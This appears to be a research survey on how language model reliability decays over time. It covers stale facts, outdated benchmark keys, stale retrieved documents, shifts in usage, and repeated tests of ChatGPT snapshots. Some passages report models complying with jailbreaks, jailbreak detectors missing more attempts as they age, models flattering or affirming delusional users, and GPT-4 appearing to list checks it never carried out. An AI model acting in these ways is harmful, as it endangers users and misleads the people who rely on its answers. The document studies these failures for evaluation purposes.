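| Anachronism | No | An earlier holder | Owner of Dynabook in 2020: Toshiba (in fact Sharp) |
| Stale recall | Yes | A holder who had already left before the cutoff | Coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026: Tuchel (in fact Luis Enrique) |
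| Obsolete-current | Yes | The holder at the cutoff | Governor of Pennsylvania in 2024: Wolf (in fact Shapiro) |
| Confabulation | Yes | Someone who never held the post | Coach of NK Lokomotiva in 2026: Bilić (in fact Jelavić) |

Stale recall and obsolete-current answers are both stale in the ordinary sense because they were once right, whereas a confabulated answer never was. This difference matters when judging how far an old test result has decayed. An obsolete-current answer would have passed a test before the fact changed and fails one afterwards, which is the kind of failure that $A$ counts. A model that invents a coach for an obscure football club may well have invented one before the coach changed, so the change may add no new failure.

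Confabulation was the more common error on changed facts. It accounted for 71% of Llama 2's wrong answers in these three states, and between 52% and 86% for the other five models. The largest of the six models has nine billion parameters and some of the clubs are little known, so bigger models would probably invent fewer names.

### Detecting a stale answer from inside the model

Elbadry and colleagues tried to flag answers to changed facts using several measures of the model's uncertainty, and none did much better than guessing. One measure was how spread out the model's token probabilities were. With a threshold set to catch the most uncertain fifth, it missed 55% of stale recalls. In about 31% of stale recalls, the model's confidence was higher than for the typical correct answer. The model is retrieving something it learned, and nothing in that retrieval shows that the fact is out of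 date.

They then trained *probes*, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal state as it begins its answer. If $h$ is the list of numbers that makes up the state at one layer of the network, the probe computes

$$\hat y=\sigma(w^{\top}h+b),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes the result into a value between 0 and 1, and training sets $w$ and $b$ so that $\hat y$ is high when the fact has changed since the model's cutoff. They divided the data by fact, so the probe never met a test fact in training.

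Elbadry and colleagues score their probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen changed fact above a randomly chosen unchanged one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. Their first probes scored between 0.94 and 0.98, but they warn that these figures are inflated. A fact can only have changed since the cutoff if the question is about a later year, so a probe can do well by reading the year in the question. When they trained and tested again using only questions about years after each model's cutoff, the scores fell by 0.07 on average, to between 0.83 and 0.95, and the best layer to probe changed in five of the six models. A separate probe for telling stale recall from confabulation scored between 0.89 and 0.99.

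In another check, the researchers gave identical questions to two models, one with a training cutoff before the relevant fact changed and one with a cutoff after. The older model's probe gave the higher score in at least 97.5% of cases. The researchers take this as proof that the probes read each model's own state of knowledge, but a probe that had learned to compare the year in the question with its model's cutoff could produce some of the same pattern.

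It is also unclear what the probes detect, since weights from 2022 contain no record of a change in 2024. When the researchers pushed the models' internal states along a related direction, that direction seemed to track how strongly alternative names competed during recall. If the probes rely on something similar, they are predicting which facts tend to change, and they might do worse when a post unexpectedly gets a new holder after decades. Most customers of commercial models cannot use the probes because they have no access to the internal states.

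### Answer keys that have gone out of date

Like models, tests go out of date. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined five widely used sets of factual questions. They identified the time-sensitive questions in each, looked up the current answers on the web, and compared them with the official answer keys as of 19 July 2025. One key still listed China as the world's most populous country, though India had overtaken it.

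| Benchmark | Released | Time-sensitive questions with an outdated key | Current answers that the key marked wrong, across eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 37% | 9–20% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 64% | 8–17% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 24% | 10–24% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 37% | 8–23% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 28% | 11–22% |

The percentages are shares of the time-sensitive questions only, so the effect on a benchmark's overall score is smaller. The rounded figures imply about 93 outdated questions in TriviaQA, 287 in BoolQ, 193 in Natural Questions, 59 in TruthfulQA and 78 in SelfAware.

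An outdated answer key lowers a model's score when it gives the current answer and raises it when it repeats the old one. Jiang and colleagues found that in most cases the models agreed more with current facts than with the keys. The balance shifted towards the old answers on BoolQ, which supplies a passage of text with each question. Without the passage, Qwen2.5-7B matched current facts 2.7 percentage points more often than it matched the key. With the passage, it matched the key 12.2 points more often, because the passage repeated the old fact.

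An outdated answer key makes a failure rate wrong on the day someone measures it, as the wrong answer keys in the airline tasks did. If the provider then replaces the snapshot with one that knows more recent facts, the score may fall when the customer re-runs the test with the old key, and the customer will mistake the improvement for a decline.

The exact percentages are uncertain. BoolQ contains only yes/no questions, so a figure of 64% would mean that nearly two-thirds of its time-sensitive answers had flipped, which is hard to believe. The researchers checked 105 of the looked-up answers by hand and found that about 90% correctly reflected the evidence, so some answer keys may look outdated only because the lookup returned a wrong answer.

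Jiang and colleagues also used two of the models they tested to help produce the current answers. GPT-4o mini extracted the answers from search results, and Qwen2.5-14B decided when to keep searching. On every benchmark, one of these two models had the highest share of current answers marked wrong. On Natural Questions, GPT-4o mini apparently gave the current answer to nearly every question with an outdated key. The researchers suggest that outdated keys penalize newer models more. Another possibility is that a model tends to agree with reference answers it helped to produce, including mistaken ones.

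### Medicine and software

Medical advice changes often, and Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) warn in *Facts Fade Fast* that a model that has memorised outdated findings can give harmful advice. They built two sets of medical questions from systematic reviews, which pool the results of many studies. The larger set, MedRevQA, has 16,501 question-and-answer pairs.

In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 87 medical recommendations that official sources later reversed. For example, doctors once routinely prescribed beta-blockers after a heart attack even when the heart still pumped normally, and gave vitamin D with calcium to prevent fractures. Twelve models answered questions about 33 long-settled reversals almost perfectly but did worse on recent ones. Accuracy on the recent reversals was 61% for Qwen2.5-7B, 76% for GPT-4o and 87% for Claude Opus 4.5.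 The gap was statistically significant for ten of the twelve. The two sets contain different questions, so the recent ones may also have been harder for other reasons.

The questions in such tests are directly about a recommendation, which a patient or employer may never mention. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 indirectly whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood called for action. The model applied older, less protective American standards, although European rules had set a stricter limit in February 2024, and it gave no sign that its knowledge might be out of date.

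Knowledge of a software library goes out of date when its maintainers rename or remove a function. The same code can then be correct for one user and wrong for another on the same day, depending on which version each has installed, so a dated question has to name the version as well as the date. Errors are often easier to notice than in medicine, since code that calls a missing function usually stops with an error message. Ahmed and colleagues include 60 reversals from software, 100 from law and 70 from the rules of online platforms.

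### Retrieving current documents

Retrieval is the usual remedy for stale knowledge, and it works well when the documents are current. In the same study, models followed an up-to-date document in 97% to 100% of trials. Documents can also go out of date, and Ahmed and colleagues tested what happens when they do.

They asked each question without any document and kept the ones the model answered correctly. They then asked again with one genuine but outdated document and counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer. With no instruction to trust the document, this happened on 30% of questions for Llama 3.1 8B and 37% for Qwen2.5-7B. When the prompt told the model to follow the document if it conflicted with prior knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. Companies that want an assistant to keep to their own documents give similar instructions.

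Four open models, tested on four subjects, abandoned between 17% and 91% of their correct answers after reading an outdated document. Larger models were no less likely to do this. The rate was lowest for software, at 17% to 35%, and highest for medicine. GPT-5.5 answered almost all the medical questions correctly unaided, but it abandoned 74 of its 83 correct answers after reading such a document.

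The better a model's own knowledge is, the more reliable its documents have to be. Let $a$ be the model's accuracy without documents, $g$ its accuracy with a current one, $P$ the share of right answers that an outdated one overturns, and $r$ the share of questions for which the system fetches a current document. If an outdated document never corrects a wrong answer, retrieval helps only when

$$r\,g+(1-r)\,a\,(1-P)>a .$$

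Suppose $g$ is 98% and $P$ is 37%. A model that is right 61% of the time unaided gains from retrieval if more than about 38% of the documents are current. A model that is right 95% of the time needs more than about 92% to be current. For events after the cutoff, unaided accuracy $a$ is close to zero, so almost any retrieval helps, whereas retrieval can do harm on facts that the model already has right.

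Putting dates on documents did not solve the problem. For 50 of the reversals, Ahmed and colleagues showed models the same old document twice, changing only the question's date from before the recommendation expired to after. The models' answers changed only modestly. When the researchers explicitly stated when the recommendation had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and Llama 3.1 70B in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less. For the shop, this means that "valid until 30 June" on the old returns policy would help more than the date it was written.

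A company can also filter documents before the model sees them. A ranking method that favoured newer documents reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate, a small gain compared with the damage. It achieved little when dates were missing, and wrong dates could push the outdated document to the top. The study's automatic grader agreed with human judges on 92.5% of a sample of answers, so grading errors are unlikely to account for damage this large.

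Assistants that store notes about past conversations face the same risk. *Fortunate Recall* (2026) gave a model the ten most relevant facts from a memory store for each question. A judging model classed 18% to 30% of the answers as confabulated when every retrieved fact was current, and 72% to 78% when at least one was out of date. Correct answers fell from 20–25% to 5–10%. The paper attributes these differences to the outdated facts, but it only sorted the questions by whether an outdated fact was retrieved, and questions about things that change may also be harder to answer. The judge's "confabulated" category probably includes answers that Elbadry and colleagues would call stale.

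### How often users would notice

Most of these experiments test facts that were likely to change or had already changed. Elbadry and colleagues chose positions whose holders change often, Cheng and colleagues chose the most edited pages on Wikipedia, and Ahmed and colleagues chose only advice that had been reversed. From the results, a customer can learn how a model behaves once a fact has changed, but very little about how many of its users ask about such facts. If 2% of requests concern changed facts and the assistant gets 80% of those wrong, stale knowledge adds 1.6 percentage points to the failure rate. If the share is 10%, it adds 8 percentage points.

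The experiments also don't give a rate of decay that someone could apply to a new model. SelfAware is four years newer than Natural Questions, but a larger share of its time-sensitive answers had gone out of date, partly because some of its questions come from older collections. Facts about football coaches go out of date within a season or two, while many others last for decades. When a customer pins a model snapshot, its knowledge stays fixed, so the number of changed facts can only grow, at a pace that depends on the subject.

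Telling a current model to behave as if its knowledge had ended several years ago is an unreliable way to measure that pace, because later knowledge leaks into the answers. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this method with three models. On factual questions, the basic instruction succeeded between 65% and 81% of the time, and the paper's improved prompts never exceeded 83%. *Is Your LLM Outdated?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues) avoids leaked answers by testing models on newly written text and on predictions of events. That design suits a comparison of models, but a customer who wants to know how much stale knowledge affects their own use still needs to count how many requests depend on facts that have changed.

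## Usage records: how requests change and what that does to performance

An operator needs usage logs to find out how many requests depend on facts that have changed, or how the mix of requests has changed since a test. Most companies keep these logs private, but a few have published summaries.

### A year of ChatGPT messages

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and picked one message at random from each. The researchers came from OpenAI, Duke and Harvard, and the National Bureau of Economic Research circulated the study. The sample covers only personal accounts and excludes users under 18, people who had opted out of sharing messages for training, deleted conversations, and logged-out users.

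No researcher read the messages. Software removed personal details, and then a language model, gpt-5-mini, sorted each message into categories. The model's input included up to ten earlier messages, since a request like "10 more" is unclear without them. The researchers checked the model's labels against human labels on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

Between June 2024 and June 2025, the topics of messages changed, and the share unrelated to paid work rose from 53% to 73%. Daily messages grew from 451 million to 2,627 million over the same period, so the number of work messages more than tripled even as their share fell.

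| Topic | July 2024 | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 36% | 24% |
| Practical guidance | 29% | 29% |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% |
| Technical help | 12% | 5% |
| Images and other media | 2% | 7% |
| Everything else (by subtraction) | 7% | 11% |

Writing and technical help together fell from 48% of messages to about 29%. The total variation distance between the two mixes is therefore at least 19 points, which on its own would allow the failure rate to rise by as much. An operator who knows the failure rate for each kind of request can set a much lower limit. If those rates stay the same and only the shares move, then

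$$|F' - F| \le d\,(f_{\max} - f_{\min}),$$

where $F$ and $F'$ are the old and new overall rates, $d$ is the distance calculated from the shares, and $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest failure rates of any kind. Each request that moves from one kind to another can add at most the difference between the worst kind and the best. In the shop's case this gives 20% × 9 points, or 1.8 points, which is exactly the rise from 2.1% to 3.9%. If ChatGPT's failure rates ran from 2% to 10% across these topics (invented figures), a year's change in topics would move the overall rate by about 1.5 points at most.

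That calculation assumes that requests within a topic stay equally hard over time. This is doubtful for broad topics, since writing requests in 2025 may be quite different from those in 2024.

The system seems to handle some topics better than others. A second classifier looked for signs of satisfaction or annoyance in the user's next message. Good reactions outnumbered bad ones by more than seven to one for self-expression, such as chat and personal reflection, but by only 2.7 to one for technical help and 1.7 to one for images and other media. Technical help shrank as a share of requests, which would raise the average, while media grew, which would lower it. Across all topics, good reactions were about three times as common as bad ones in late 2024 and more than four times as common by July 2025. Better models may explain the improvement, but users' requests changed in the same months as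 OpenAI's models, and the ratio can't separate the two effects.

Changes to the system can also alter what people ask for. Media requests jumped in April 2025, when OpenAI released new image-generation features, and then settled at a higher level than before. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that technical help declined partly because programmers moved to the API and to coding tools. A customer who retests an upgraded system on last year's requests may miss new uses that the upgrade encouraged.

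### Old users and new users

Requests can change even when the customers stay the same, as they did in the ChatGPT data. Chatterji and colleagues grouped users by the quarter in which they signed up. Later groups used ChatGPT less for work from the start, but the non-work share also rose within every group, and the earliest group's figures stayed very close to the overall average. Most of the change therefore happened within existing groups.

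Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, studied how people used Microsoft's Bing Copilot from April to September 2024. They sampled about 1,000 conversations a day to track the whole population, and separately followed 11,905 new users through all their conversations in that period. Across the population, messages per conversation and the length of users' sentences, a proxy for complexity, both rose by a factor of about 1.5. Simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% of conversations to 49.2%, and requests to generate text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%.

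Individual users changed much less. The complexity of their messages rose by 6% to 10% over their time with the product. The population trend came from new users, who behaved differently from earlier users starting with their first conversations.

These findings may be compatible, since a group's mix of requests can change even if no member's mix does. The ChatGPT figures count messages, so a group's non-work share rises if the members who use it for personal matters start sending more. The two products and periods also differ, and Hicke and Tomlinson note that opposite changes by different users would cancel out in their averages. The safe course for an operator is to sample current requests from all users, since a sample of regular customers would have missed most of the change in Copilot.

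The same study also covers WildChat, a dataset of conversations with OpenAI's models. Its creators offered free access to the models through Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, to people who agreed to share their conversations. Messages per conversation and sentence length fell slightly in WildChat. Text generation rose from 22.8% to 55.3% of conversations between March 2023 and August 2024, a far larger shift than in Copilot. WildChat's users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users in their choice of tasks and subjects.

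Hicke and Tomlinson called a WildChat conversation "templated" if at least 100 conversations shared its first 500 characters, which usually means that a program sent it. Templated conversations make up 39% of the 4.8-million-conversation version of the dataset, and most of them date from after September 2024. Researchers use WildChat widely because it is public, but changes in its requests may not reflect changes in what typical customers ask.

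Hicke and Tomlinson also tried to measure success by having GPT-4o-mini judge whether the assistant had completed each user's task. The completion rate rose over time in both products. To check the labels, they annotated 300 WildChat conversations themselves. They agreed with each other on 62% of them, and with the model on 52% and 39%. The sample deliberately included many of the rarer labels, and they estimate that agreement on ordinary conversations would be 72% and 81%. Many conversations that the model marked incomplete contained no task, such as one where the user only typed "Hi". If customers begin to arrive with clearer requests, the measured completion rate will rise even without any improvement in the assistant.

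### From questions to delegated work

Those records mostly describe people asking questions and requesting text. By 2026, a growing share of use had moved to *agents*, systems that carry out a task in many steps by running commands, opening files and using other software. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that weekly users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and office work, increased more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June 2026.

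The shift to agents looks larger in logs that count output than in logs that count users. In the 28 days to 11 June 2026, fewer than 1% of active individual users of ChatGPT or Codex used Codex, but it produced 16.5% of the text that the two products generated for individuals. Among business customers, 17.3% used Codex, and it produced 63.3% of the text.

Codex users also sent longer tasks. A classifier estimated how long each request would take an experienced person without AI. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of individual users who sent at least one request estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1% to 25.6%, and the share who sent at least one estimated at an hour or more rose from 35.4% to 70.2%. Part of the rise may reflect heavier use, because someone who sends more requests is more likely to send at least one long one. The direction is more certain than the exact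 numbers, because a model made the estimates and they cover a 0.1% sample of individual accounts that allowed OpenAI to train on their data.

Independent evidence on software supports this. *Agentic Much?* (2026) reports traces of coding agents in 22% to 29% of 128,018 GitHub projects by February 2026, with most of the adoption between March and October 2025.

A failure rate measured on short questions is a poor guide to performance on long tasks. An agent that does each step correctly 99% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake will finish a ten-step task about 90% of the time and a 50-step task about 60% of the time. Real agents catch some of their own errors, so their success rate may fall more slowly as tasks get longer. Still, when a customer's staff begin to delegate day-long tasks, they are making a kind of request that the earlier test did not include, even if the subject and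 the model are the same.

### Testing small models on later prompts

Logs record how requests change but rarely show how much worse a model does as a result. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, ran an experiment on this using a method they call LENS. They took about 479,000 English conversations, dated April 2023 to May 2024, from an earlier version of WildChat and removed repeated prompts. They kept the first prompt and first reply of each conversation, sorted these pairs by date, and divided them into 12 periods of equal size.

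For each test period, they fine-tuned two copies of the same small model, each on 10,000 prompts and replies. One copy was trained on conversations up to some earlier period, and the other, which they call the oracle, on conversations up to and including the test period. Both then answered the same 100 prompts from the test period, none of which were in the oracle's training data. GPT-4o compared each pair of answers and chose the better one or declared a tie.

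They repeated this for 64 combinations of training and test periods, with three starting models: Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion. They made similar comparisons between eight groups of users, sorted by when the users first appeared and how often they wrote, and between nine regions, including California, Paris and Tokyo. They trained one model on data from the group or region being tested and the other on data from a different one.

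| What differed between training and test | Lost to the oracle | Won | Tied | Similarity of prompts (1 = identical) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 44% | 37% | 16% | 0.54 |
| User group | 87% | 2% | 9% | 0.61 |
| Region | 88% | 1% | 9% | 0.05 |

The abstract reports "large performance drops (73% average loss)". The 73% is the average of the three figures in the "lost" column, which give the share of comparisons that the judge awarded to the other model. It does not mean that accuracy fell by 73% or that the model failed on 73% of requests. At the tie rate in the time tests, two equally good models would each lose about 41% of comparisons. Older training data raised the loss rate by only about four points, from 41% to 44% (both rounded).

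Seegmiller and Preum found that models tended to lose more comparisons as their training data got older. In one example, a model trained on the first four periods lost 53% of comparisons on prompts from four periods later. The trend can't be very steep, though, because the standard deviation of loss rates across time settings was about five points, roughly what chance alone produces with only 100 comparisons per setting.

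The design may also understate the effect of time. The oracle's training data came from every period up to the test, so for the last period only about a twelfth of it, or some 830 examples, was current. The experiment measures how much a developer gains by adding some recent prompts to old ones, which may be less than a model loses as its training data ages.

### Why the larger gaps may be inflated

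Models trained on the wrong user group or region won only 1% or 2% of comparisons. If people in Paris and Tokyo asked for somewhat different things, one would expect a model trained on the wrong city to lose more often than it won, but still to win a fair number of comparisons, so these results need a closer look.

The measured differences in the prompts don't explain the pattern either. The last column of the table gives MAUVE scores, which compare the distribution of content in two collections of text, with higher scores meaning more similar. Random samples from WildChat scored 0.96 against each other. Prompts from different user groups were slightly more alike than prompts from different periods, yet the loss rate across groups was twice the rate across periods. Prompts from California and Tokyo scored 0.54, the same as the average pair of time periods, but models trained on Tokyo's prompts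 lost 77% of comparisons on California's.

Templates are one likely cause. Seegmiller and Preum removed exact duplicates, but this leaves in copies of a template that differ by one line. One template, which asked for a very short reply to an inserted message, appeared several times in their sample of 30 prompt pairs from user groups. An oracle trained on hundreds of filled-in copies of a template will do better on the next copy than a model that has seen none, even if it is no better at following instructions in general.

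Individual users' habits could have the same effect. Two of the published examples from Pennsylvania ask for scripts about American college sports teams and might well come from one person. The researchers split prompts at random within each group and region, so one person's requests could end up in both the oracle's training data and the test data.

It is hard to tell how much of LENS's data is templated. Hicke and Tomlinson's figure of 39% doesn't apply directly, because most of those conversations date from after LENS's data ends. However, the second most common template, instructions for writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney, appears 145,547 times and is not part of the later surge. One of Seegmiller and Preum's examples from the tenth period closely resembles it. Putting all of each user's prompts in either the training set or the test set would show how much of the 88%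 remains.

The time comparisons are less vulnerable to this problem because both models drew on the same earlier periods, so any long-running template was available to both. The problem is also a reason not to treat the gap between 44% and 88% as evidence that time matters less than who is asking. In Copilot, requests changed over time mainly because new users arrived. If the larger losses are real, an operator has more reason to worry about a new group of customers than about the date.

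Seegmiller and Preum conclude that the ability to follow instructions does not carry over between these settings, but this is far from established for frontier models. The models they tested learned how an assistant should answer from at most 10,000 examples, while commercial models are trained for much longer on more varied material and are probably less sensitive to any one group's habits. The 14-billion-parameter model did no better than the 7-billion one. It lost 45% of the time comparisons, against 44% for the smaller model, and 89% of the user-group comparisons, against 88%, but the largest systems are far larger than either.

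The experiment also doesn't measure a failure rate. GPT-4o chose the better of two answers, but both or neither might have been good enough for the user. The result applies most directly to a company that tunes a small model on its own customers' past requests and then doesn't update it. That company has reason to compare its model with a freshly tuned copy occasionally, but it can't use the 44% to estimate how many more requests will fail.

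### How misuse detectors age

Some users deliberately change their requests to get past a safeguard. A safety classifier that screens for such attempts has two failure rates, the share of attempts it misses and the share of ordinary requests it wrongly flags.

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a jailbreak detector on one month of data and tested it on the following nine months. The share of jailbreak attempts it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%, so by the end the miss rate was more than 20 times what an operator would have estimated from a test at the start.

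Frequent retraining prevented most of this decline. With both detectors set to flag 0.1% of ordinary requests by mistake, the one trained only on the first month missed about 4% of attempts over the whole period, while the one retrained every week missed 0.3%. The weekly version learned from its own earlier classifications, with no new human labels, and did as well as a version that received correct labels each week.

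The data contain 3,900 jailbreak attempts and 19,650 ordinary requests from February to December 2023. Companies do not publish the records needed for a direct test, so Piet and colleagues partly simulated the daily mix from the changing popularity of known attempts on a public website. They also assumed that nobody was adapting to the detector. If people were, its miss rate could rise faster. They warn that retraining the detector on its own labels works only while change is gradual, because a detector that fails to recognise a completely new method will label it harmless and then be trained on that error.

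New kinds of misuse kept appearing in 2026. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a safety filter from the security company Sangfor that had to cover 15 new threat scenarios in two months. This shows how quickly threats changed, but not how the filter's error rate rose over time. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) contains data that could be used to measure such a rise. Its 30,552 distinct, dated attacks on agents that read web pages were recorded in real traffic between September 2025 and September 2026, so a tester can choose a cutoff date and measure how well a detector handles later attacks.

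## Repeated tests of one model name on different dates

An operator can see from logs what people ask, but has to send the same requests on a second date to estimate $V$, the share of requests on which the system now gives a different outcome.

The best-known study of this kind is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which Chen, Zaharia and Zou first posted in July 2023 and later revised. Its models are long out of date, but the argument over its results shows how easily people misread such comparisons.

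### GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in March and June 2023

OpenAI's API then offered two snapshots of each model, dated March and June 2023. Chen, Zaharia and Zou sent the same prompts to all four snapshots, with the default system prompt and a temperature of 0.1 to limit randomness. The first version of the paper had four tasks (prime numbers, sensitive questions, code and visual puzzles), and the revised version has eight.

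| Task in the revised version | What the figure counts | GPT-4, March to June | GPT-3.5, March to June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite, 1,000 numbers | Correct | 84.0% to 51.1% | 49.6% to 76.2% |
| Counting "happy" numbers, 500 questions | Correct | 83.6% to 35.2% | 30.6% to 48.2% |
| Sensitive questions, 100 | Answered directly | 21% to 5% | 2% to 8% |
| Opinion survey, 1,506 questions | Answered | 97.6% to 22.1% | Up 2 points |
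| Code for 50 easy programming problems | Ran as returned | 52% to 10% | 22% to 2% |
| Questions needing several Wikipedia lookups | Matched the answer key | 1.2% to 37.8% | Down almost 9 points |
| US medical licensing exam | Correct | 86.6% to 82.4% | Down 0.8 points |
| Visual puzzles, 467 | Matched the answer key | Up 2 points, to 27.4% | Up 2 points, to 12.2% |

GPT-4 did worse on some tasks and better on others, and GPT-3.5 often moved in the opposite direction. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou said it was very difficult to tell in general whether either model was improving. Averaging the results across tasks would not answer that question, because the researchers chose the tasks to show that large changes happen, not to represent what customers ask.

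Some of the change was an improvement in safety. The researchers wrapped 100 sensitive questions, which a model should not answer directly, in a popular jailbreak, a script that tells the model to play an amoral chatbot. The March version of GPT-4 answered 78% of them and the June version 31%. An operator still relying on the March figure for the June version would have overestimated the risk.

On the medical exam, a small drop in GPT-4's average accuracy hid larger changes in its individual answers. Accuracy fell by 4.2 points, but 12.2% of the answers were different in June. The share of answers that went from right to wrong was 4.2 points larger than the share that went from wrong to right, and the two shares add up to at most 12.2%. So between 4.2% and 8.2% of the answers became wrong, and up to 4.0% became right. For a hospital, the newly wrong answers might matter much more than the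 average.

### The prime-number dispute

The first version of *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* reported that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying primes fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, a result that made headlines. All 500 test numbers were prime, so a program that always replied "composite" would have scored zero.

For the revision, the researchers added 500 composite numbers, drawn at random from the composites between 1,000 and 20,000. On the enlarged test, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. In June, it called 488 of the 500 primes composite, so it was right on 12 of them, or 2.4%, the same as in the first version. It was also right on 499 of the 500 composites, for a total of 511 correct answers in 1,000. The June score was higher than in the first version because half of the numbers were now composite and the model almost always answered "composite".

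In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, had already made this objection. In their own test on composites, the March version almost always guessed "prime". The revised figures seem to contradict that result. If the March version again got 97.6% of the primes right, its overall accuracy of 84.0% means it also got about 352 of the 500 composites right, or 70%.

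The two results are compatible because the researchers chose their composites differently. Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes and left out any number with a factor below 30, so that the last digit would not reveal the answer. About 67% of randomly drawn composites in the same range end in an even digit or a 5. A model that checked only the last digit and called everything else prime would therefore score about 67% on random composites and almost 0% on Narayanan and Kapoor's. The March version's results are similar, and Chen, Zaharia and Zou mention that it recognised composites divisible by 2 or 5.

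By June the model had mostly stopped writing out even a rudimentary check before answering. The prompt asked it to think step by step, but its average reply fell from 638 characters in March to four in June, often just "No". Without that instruction, the March version scored 59.6%, about 24 points lower than with it. The instruction made almost no difference to the June version's score.

Narayanan and Kapoor thought that even the March version only appeared to carry out the calculations. In one reply, for example, it listed every prime it needed to check as a divisor, then stated that none of them worked without doing any of the divisions. Chen, Zaharia and Zou read eight of the March replies and judged the logic mostly sound, with the right conclusion in seven. One reply included the false claim that 4,323 is not divisible by 3 (3 × 1,441 = 4,323). The two groups disagreed partly about how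 much written work counts as carrying out a calculation, and Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that there was a grey area.

The happy-number task, which Chen, Zaharia and Zou added in the revision, is better evidence that something useful was lost. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 is happy because 1 + 9 = 10 and 1 + 0 = 1. Each question asked how many happy numbers lie in a short interval. The June version answered "one" most of the time and scored 35.2%, so guessing gets about a third of the questions right. The March version scored 83.6% when it wrote out its steps and 27.0% when the prompt didn't ask for them, so writing out the steps improved its accuracy.

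GPT-4 may still have been able to count happy numbers. The same prompt had stopped producing the steps, but nobody had shown that other prompts would also fail. In their notes for a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) wrote that there was no evidence that capability had degraded, but that slightly different prompts were now needed to bring it out. They also distinguished the paper's claims from a rumour that OpenAI had secretly weakened GPT-4 to save money. OpenAI had denied the rumour, and Zaharia confirmed that he and his co-authors were not suggesting it.

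### Formatting, and the damage to a deployer

The share of working code fell from 52% to 10% mostly because the June version put three backquote marks before and after the code, although the prompt asked for code only. Chat windows use these marks to format code, but Python cannot run them. In the revision, Chen, Zaharia and Zou removed everything that wasn't code and ran the tests again.

| Version | Passed as returned | Passed after removing the extra text |
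|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 52% | 52% |
| GPT-4, June | 10% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 22% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 2% | 48% |

With the formatting removed, GPT-4's code appears to have improved from 52% to 70%. But with only 50 problems, that is a rise from 26 solved to 35, and the standard error of the difference is almost 10 percentage points. The improvement could be chance, but the fall from 52% to 10% is about five standard errors.

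When GPT-4 was used to write short programs that were run automatically, its failure rate rose from about one in two with the March version to nine in ten with the June version. Results changed even more in another test, in which Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave GPT-4 200 research abstracts and told it to answer yes or no in square brackets. It followed the instruction 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June, because it had begun to capitalise the first letter. Software that looked for the lower-case word would have rejected nearly every reply.

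Formatting can also make a model look worse in the earlier test. GPT-4 scored 1.2% in March on questions needing several lookups, partly because LangChain, a software library that passes the model's requests to a search tool, returned an error when the model's output wasn't in the required layout. In one published example, the March version had found the right answer but LangChain couldn't read it.

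Customers see the same failure rate whether capability or behaviour has changed. The difference matters to someone relying on a reliability estimate only when the system needs repair. If only the behaviour has changed, a new prompt or a few lines of code to strip the backquotes may be enough, but a lost ability requires a different model. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that finding a prompt that works reliably takes a lot of effort, and a change in behaviour can undo that work.

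### Two releases or one release that changed

Chen, Zaharia and Zou put "same" in quotation marks when they described the service they studied. They tested two separately dated snapshots of each model, so their results show how much two releases can differ. The results do not show that the March snapshot, or any other pinned version, changed after its release. Customers who requested the March snapshot by name would have avoided the differences in the table for as long as OpenAI kept serving it, while those who used an alias would have met them all on the day it switched to the newer snapshot.

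Several later studies compare releases in the same way. *The Moving Target* audits three successive generations of each of four openly available chat model lines (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma), using 180 evaluations on five trustworthiness-related tests, with 36,000 graded items. Scores changed between neighbouring generations by clearly more than expected if nothing had changed. Kaplan (2026) reports in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that Naser (2026) traced changes in moral values across released editions of 14 models. Such studies are a reason to test each new edition, but they do not measure what happens to an edition between its release and its withdrawal.

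### One alias, two months apart

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested one model name on two dates, which is closer to the situation of a customer who never changes their code. The results on the two dates were almost opposite.

The study examined how chatbots respond to people who are slipping into delusion. Its tests build on SpiralBench, a benchmark by co-author Sam Paech. In each conversation, an open model, Kimi K2, plays a trusting, suggestible user for 20 turns. The opening messages cover subjects such as vaccine conspiracies, signs hidden in everyday noise, and a feeling of remembering the future. A grader marks each reply for helpful behaviours, such as disagreeing with the user or suggesting professional help, and for harmful ones, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true. It rates the strength of each instance from 1 to 3.

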